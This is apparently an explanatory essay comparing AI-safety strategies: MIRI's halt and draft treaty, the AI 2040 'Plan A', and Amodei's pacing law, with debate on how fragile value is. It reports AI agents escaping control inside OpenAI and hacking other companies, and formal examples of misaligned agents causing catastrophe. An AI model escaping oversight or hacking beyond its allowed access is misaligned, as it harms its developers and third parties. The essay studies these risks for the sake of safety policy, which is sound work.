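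Yudkowsky himself has used a lower bar than "almost all". In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, he asked what the reason for such an outcome would be. To count as "okay", an outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value that a correctly built CEV could have attained, and people now alive must not die or suffer some other awful fate. In March 2026 the leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being unfailingly nice. A worldwide halt while people make themselves smarter stood at 7%. Both percentages are conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't measure how likely one is.

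By MacAskill's numbers, the average surviving future would fall short of even the 20% bar. Whether a future meets that bar depends heavily on whether value grows in proportion to resources. A millionth of 1% of Yudkowsky's cosmic endowment is still four trillion stars, and many people would be content with that.

### Why a wonderful future might fall short

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They argue that this world could still have lost most of the value available to it. It might be far too small, if more happy lives are better. The society might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. It might fill space with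 blissful minds when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters.

People living in a flawed future might not notice its flaws. Most societies since the start of farming have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, often without seeing them as wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating a future's value as the product of many factors, so that one bad factor can ruin the total. Ten factors at 80% each would leave about 11% of the possible value.

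MacAskill and Moorhouse define "most of the value" in terms of gambles, and this is the weak point of their argument. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 60% of the best future, then a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would prefer the certain utopia has what they call an "easygoing" view, and for that person survival with freedom and plenty may be nearly all that a good outcome requires. They reply that a plausible moral view that stays easygoing is surprisingly hard to spell out.

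### Near misses in a formal model

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study a narrower version of the worry. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values are close to human values by some test, and then release it. A goal is "catastrophic" if pursuing it with ever more power drives human value to its minimum. They examine whether such a goal can pass the test.

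In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, an agent can pass a test of agreement with people's ratings and still cause a catastrophe if the test allows even one error. For example, a railway junction with two trains and two switches has four possible arrangements. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1, so it makes the trains crash. Twenty switches would allow over a million arrangements, and one error would still be enough. The test can safely allow more errors if people count many states as perfect, because a catastrophic goal must then be wrong about all of them.

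In a continuous world, a catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows some error, however strict. The proof constructs such a goal by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst possible state. In a third version, the agent cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. An AI that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and happy customers might still give up customer satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

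These results show that ruinous near misses exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked goal "not particularly natural" and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also assume unlimited optimisation, and recommend AI designs that optimise less hard. So the model is a reason not to push an imperfect goal to extremes, but it doesn't support any particular value of *F*.

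### Would people find the target?

Even if few possible futures are good, people could still reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers build aircraft although very few arrangements of metal can fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with time to reflect would aim at the same good future. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. They may disagree more as they pursue their different goals further, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

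If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them decline to act on them. If there are none, people may reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions. Even two people who both wanted as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. This is a larger-scale version of the objection that CEV may not cohere. People's extrapolated wishes might overlap on what to avoid but very little on what to build, in which case Soares's 95% would depend on whose ideal values the AI served.

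MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade helps much less when both sides want as much matter as possible for incompatible purposes. Threats could also ruin trade, much as in Cederborg's example, because a group can extract concessions by threatening to create whatever another group most hates. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of its potential. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments, though this is an informal judgement not based on a model.

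### Could an aligned superintelligence settle it later?

A simple argument for leaving these questions until later is that nobody will get to choose if superintelligence is misaligned, while an aligned superintelligence can help people choose far better than they could now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has little point if AI will soon do it much faster.

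*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some choices come too early to defer. A small group might use AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent to seize a country, and would then control whatever came next. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The paper's example is a deal between the United States and China to share power after superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on the same timing, since rivals can agree to it most easily before anyone knows what it will recommend.

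The reply doesn't require anyone to decide now what the best future is. MacAskill thinks committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He aims instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. This is close to Yudkowsky's second test for a strategy. Deferring most questions of value is reasonable if a Task AGI removes the danger and its owners then let others take part in the choice. But a Task AGI does what its owners tell it, so who owns it has to be settled before there is a superintelligence to consult.

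## How MIRI's plans answered the question, 2017 to 2026

MIRI gave its own answer to the question of who should own the first AGI in December 2017, as part of a plan that starts from a good long-run future and works backwards. MIRI (2017) set it out in a fundraising appeal, under the heading "Strategic background". The method was to take a desired outcome, ask how it would most likely come about, and repeat the question until the answer was something people could do straight away. This produced eight steps:

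1. **Good outcomes.** Humanity works out the best possible long-run future for all sentient beings and brings it about.
2. **A stable period.** Before that, people have time to improve their judgement and to solve alignment for autonomous AGI.
3. **An end to the acute risk period.** This is MIRI's term for the time in which someone could destroy the world soon after learning how to build general AI.
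4. **A risk-reducing technology.** Somebody uses it to end that period.
5. **Task-directed AGI.** A Task AGI develops the technology, because MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
6. **A minimal aligned AGI.** Its developers give it only the abilities this job requires, since every further ability makes alignment harder.
7. **An adequate project.** The developers are far enough ahead of their rivals to spend a long time on safety. They can also explain what each part of their system is working on, and why the whole is safe.
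8. **Early steering.** Leading researchers choose designs that people can understand and align. MIRI thought most other designs would take years of extra work to align afterwards.

MIRI put reflection after safety because of time pressure. It thought people could say very little with confidence about the best future, and that anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out. As long as AGI might cause a catastrophe within decades, everyone has a reason to rush. Cederborg's story of the uploaded group that hurries into a vote shows how the third step could succeed while the second fails.

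An "adequate" project needed, among other things, strong security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. MIRI believed no existing project met all the conditions. A reply under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains two of the vaguer conditions. Trustworthy command meant that managers without technical training could not stop the technical leaders from deleting the code or abandoning the project. Commitment to the common good included enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good. So MIRI's answer on ownership relied heavily on the owners' character. None of the eight steps would have forced them to share power once the danger had passed.

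Bensinger wrote the post because people had misread the list in two ways. Some took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean a system with the bare minimum of alignment work. He replied that "minimal" refers to capabilities, and that developers should also work extremely hard on safety, so that the system fails safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended. Others took the list for MIRI's own work plan, but it described the least surprising way for things to go well, and MIRI worked only on the last step.

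MIRI had promised to explain the strategy further. A reader who asked what had happened to that explanation was told that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing. The reader also asked why MIRI had moved from building an autonomous AGI directly to doing it in two or perhaps three stages, but nobody in the thread answered.

### From research to policy

Earlier in 2017, MIRI had been fairly hopeful about research. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* says that a major effort over several years might be necessary for alignment, and "not too far off from sufficient". MIRI hired engineers and began a new research programme, but left much of the work unpublished for fear of speeding up AGI.

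In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

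In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that in 2023 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a forum in the US Senate, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. It thought such efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. A footnote recorded the dissenting view that research remained MIRI's real strength and that persuading laboratories and scientific advisers would achieve more in the short term.

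MIRI had given up on steps four to eight, but not on the first three. It still wanted to end the acute risk period and then give people time to think. The update also says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, so MIRI too would consider a permanent ban a failure.

A regulator would need to know when it was safe to start again. Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on copying human brains into computers, or on improving human minds in other ways. He thought the risks would be far lower and success much easier to recognise. A footnote says that he and Yudkowsky both think humanity should leave alignment to smarter people rather than attempt it at its present level of intelligence. Yudkowsky has since gone further, in an exchange that a reader copied under the update. He no longer believes that 30 to 50 years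 of hard work by today's civilisation would solve alignment, because he thinks its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

### The book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its central claim is that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. The condition about current techniques and understanding leaves open the possibility that someone could later build superintelligence well. The book still emphasizes extinction, as does Bensinger and colleagues' *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for new readers that ends with a call for an aggressive policy response.

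Two months later, MIRI researchers described what a halt might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main terms:

- Nobody may train a new AI using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
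- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.
- Members put pressure on countries that refuse to join or break the rules, starting with diplomacy and sanctions.

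The agreement would let people go on using existing AI and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but it would strictly limit the computation used for training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much as the agreement would allow.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt's restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the AI with due caution. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft does not list making people smarter as a condition, so its way out of the halt differs from the one Soares and Yudkowsky prefer.

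The two ways out are hard to combine. If Yudkowsky is right that institutions cannot recognise real progress on alignment, then an expert consensus is a poor signal that it is safe to restart, because the experts might agree on a method that doesn't work. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these discussions, pointed out that MIRI's campaign has a similar problem, because if policymakers can't judge alignment work, they can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about its difficulty either. He advised MIRI to rely more on other reasons for a pause.

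Events have also made the draft harder to apply. It assumes that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous AI. If they act later, they must also control how people run existing systems, which is more invasive. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) reviews the year since the book came out. By its account, Anthropic had found by March that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were hacking other companies. These events strengthen the case for a halt, but a halt agreed now would probably also have to restrict how people run some existing models.

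### Does a halt pass the two tests?

On Yudkowsky's first test, a halt is safer than building a minimal aligned AGI, because nobody has to switch on a system that might be hostile. It is less obvious that a halt is easier. Scher and colleagues believe their terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. A partial halt would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

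MIRI's strongest argument is that governments have done similar things before, such as inspecting nuclear sites, restricting weapons research and tracking dangerous materials, whereas nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that leaders who believed in even a 10% chance of extinction would have ample reason to act, since they accept far less risk from nuclear power. They respond to the objection that so much monitoring would help dictators by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

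The halt does less well on the second test, which is whether a plan has a clear path to a good outcome. People would still be able to destroy the world soon after the halt broke down, and in the earlier worked example, a civilisation that stops AI and does nothing else never reaches a good end state. Whether a halt leads to a good outcome depends on how long it lasts and what people do in that time.

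Research on algorithms is one reason a long halt is difficult. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years to keep the same degree of control. The draft therefore bans research as well as large training runs. But even if the ban slowed progress to 10% a year, the limit would have to fall below one chip after 30 years. A halt lasting decades needs to stop almost all such research or become steadily more intrusive.

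The agreement could also collapse for political reasons. If the chance of that were 1% every year, the agreement would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 3% a year, those chances would fall to 40% and 5%. (Both rates are illustrative.) So it matters a great deal whether making people smarter takes one generation or several.

Readers of MIRI's 2024 update disagreed about this. One argued that research on uploading should begin immediately because a pause would be fragile, and trained researchers would then be ready to use the time. Another replied that scanning a brain well enough to upload it was far beyond present technology, and that selecting embryos for intelligence would probably take a century or two to produce much smarter people. A third worried that even a kind person, uploaded and made superintelligent, might accidentally destroy everyone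 else over millions of subjective years. Uploading many people and improving them slowly together, so that none becomes much more powerful than the others, would reduce that danger but might not remove it.

MIRI has planned the halt in far more detail than what would follow it. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work mainly as finding ways to stop the development of superintelligence and talking to people who might help. Putting the halt first is reasonable for an organisation that expects extinction soon. But augmentation is still more a hope than a plan, with no timetable and no agreement on who would be augmented or who would check the results. A halt passes the second test only if somebody develops that plan, or if ordinary researchers turn out to be better at alignment than Yudkowsky thinks.

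### A slower race to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan with a definite end. *AI 2040* presents this plan, called "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

They strike a deal in 2029 and share research data so that each can check on the other. From 2030 to 2035 they hold AI at about the level of top human experts, then pause until 2040 to improve alignment and safety. In the introduction to their interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the decade also serves to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and payments to citizens make the average person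 richer by a similar factor.

The best argument for Plan A is that governments might keep to it. Under a total halt, they would give up most of the gains from better AI for an unknown number of years, and if the halt collapses, the race may resume at full speed. Plan A lets them have enormous growth while they wait. It also lets alignment researchers use AI as capable as the best human experts. With that help, they might get more done in ten years than people alone would in fifty. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that neither country would have to worry that the other was cutting corners.

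Scher and colleagues respond that automating alignment research might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. AI at the level of human experts may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable AI may already be dangerous. Plan A also permits much of what the draft agreement forbids, so a country that broke the deal would start much closer to dangerous AI. One commenter thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could provide 15 to 30 more years in many cases. Another asked why the project's own shutdown scenario leaves out human intelligence enhancement.

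Plan A does better than MIRI's halt at opening a path to a good outcome because it describes the path, including who holds power along the way. Its weak point is that if alignment is still unsolved by 2040, it works only if both governments are willing to keep waiting, after a decade in which AI has made them very rich. A reader also doubted that leaders who believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make such a deal would leave the technology in private hands. A government takeover would reopen the question of ownership, which the plan tries to settle by spreading power.

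### Pacing without a pause

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. He outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version (Parekh, 2026).

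Amodei's case rests on the claim that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He also argues that a democracy that stopped would risk letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first, and that sick people would wait longer for treatments. He believes safe AI is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

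This is the easiest of the three plans to start because a single country can act without waiting for a treaty. American lawmakers have begun to move toward it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. But support is not widespread, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei also wants to cooperate with China on safety while limiting its access to advanced chips. *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called his earlier essay on slowing down "fearmongering".

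| Plan | Length of delay | Route to a good outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Possibly decades | Smarter people, or a mature science of alignment | Must last a long time, and the route is only a sketch |
| Plan A | Until 2040 | A decade of alignment work, with power widely spread | Alignment may not be ready |
| Amodei's pacing | Months at a time | Developers solve alignment as they go, under outside checks | Little time if alignment is very hard |

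For anyone who counts the whole long-run future, even a tiny improvement in the odds of a good outcome would justify a ten-year delay, which is one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future. People who are ill now have a much stronger reason to prefer Amodei's pace. His worry about authoritarian states would matter on any timescale, because a slower start could let those states control the future.

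The plans differ most over how hard alignment is. A few extra months at each stage could be enough if developers are already close to a solution, while Yudkowsky's view implies that even Plan A's decade would be too short without smarter people. Each plan also needs somebody to decide when a system is safe enough to build. Amodei would give much of that work to evaluators and regulators, Plan A to two governments, and the draft agreement to a consensus of experts. If Yudkowsky is right that present institutions can't tell good alignment work from bad, any of these groups could give permission too early. Soares's proposal doesn't require them to judge an AI, but somebody would still have to decide which augmented people to trust.
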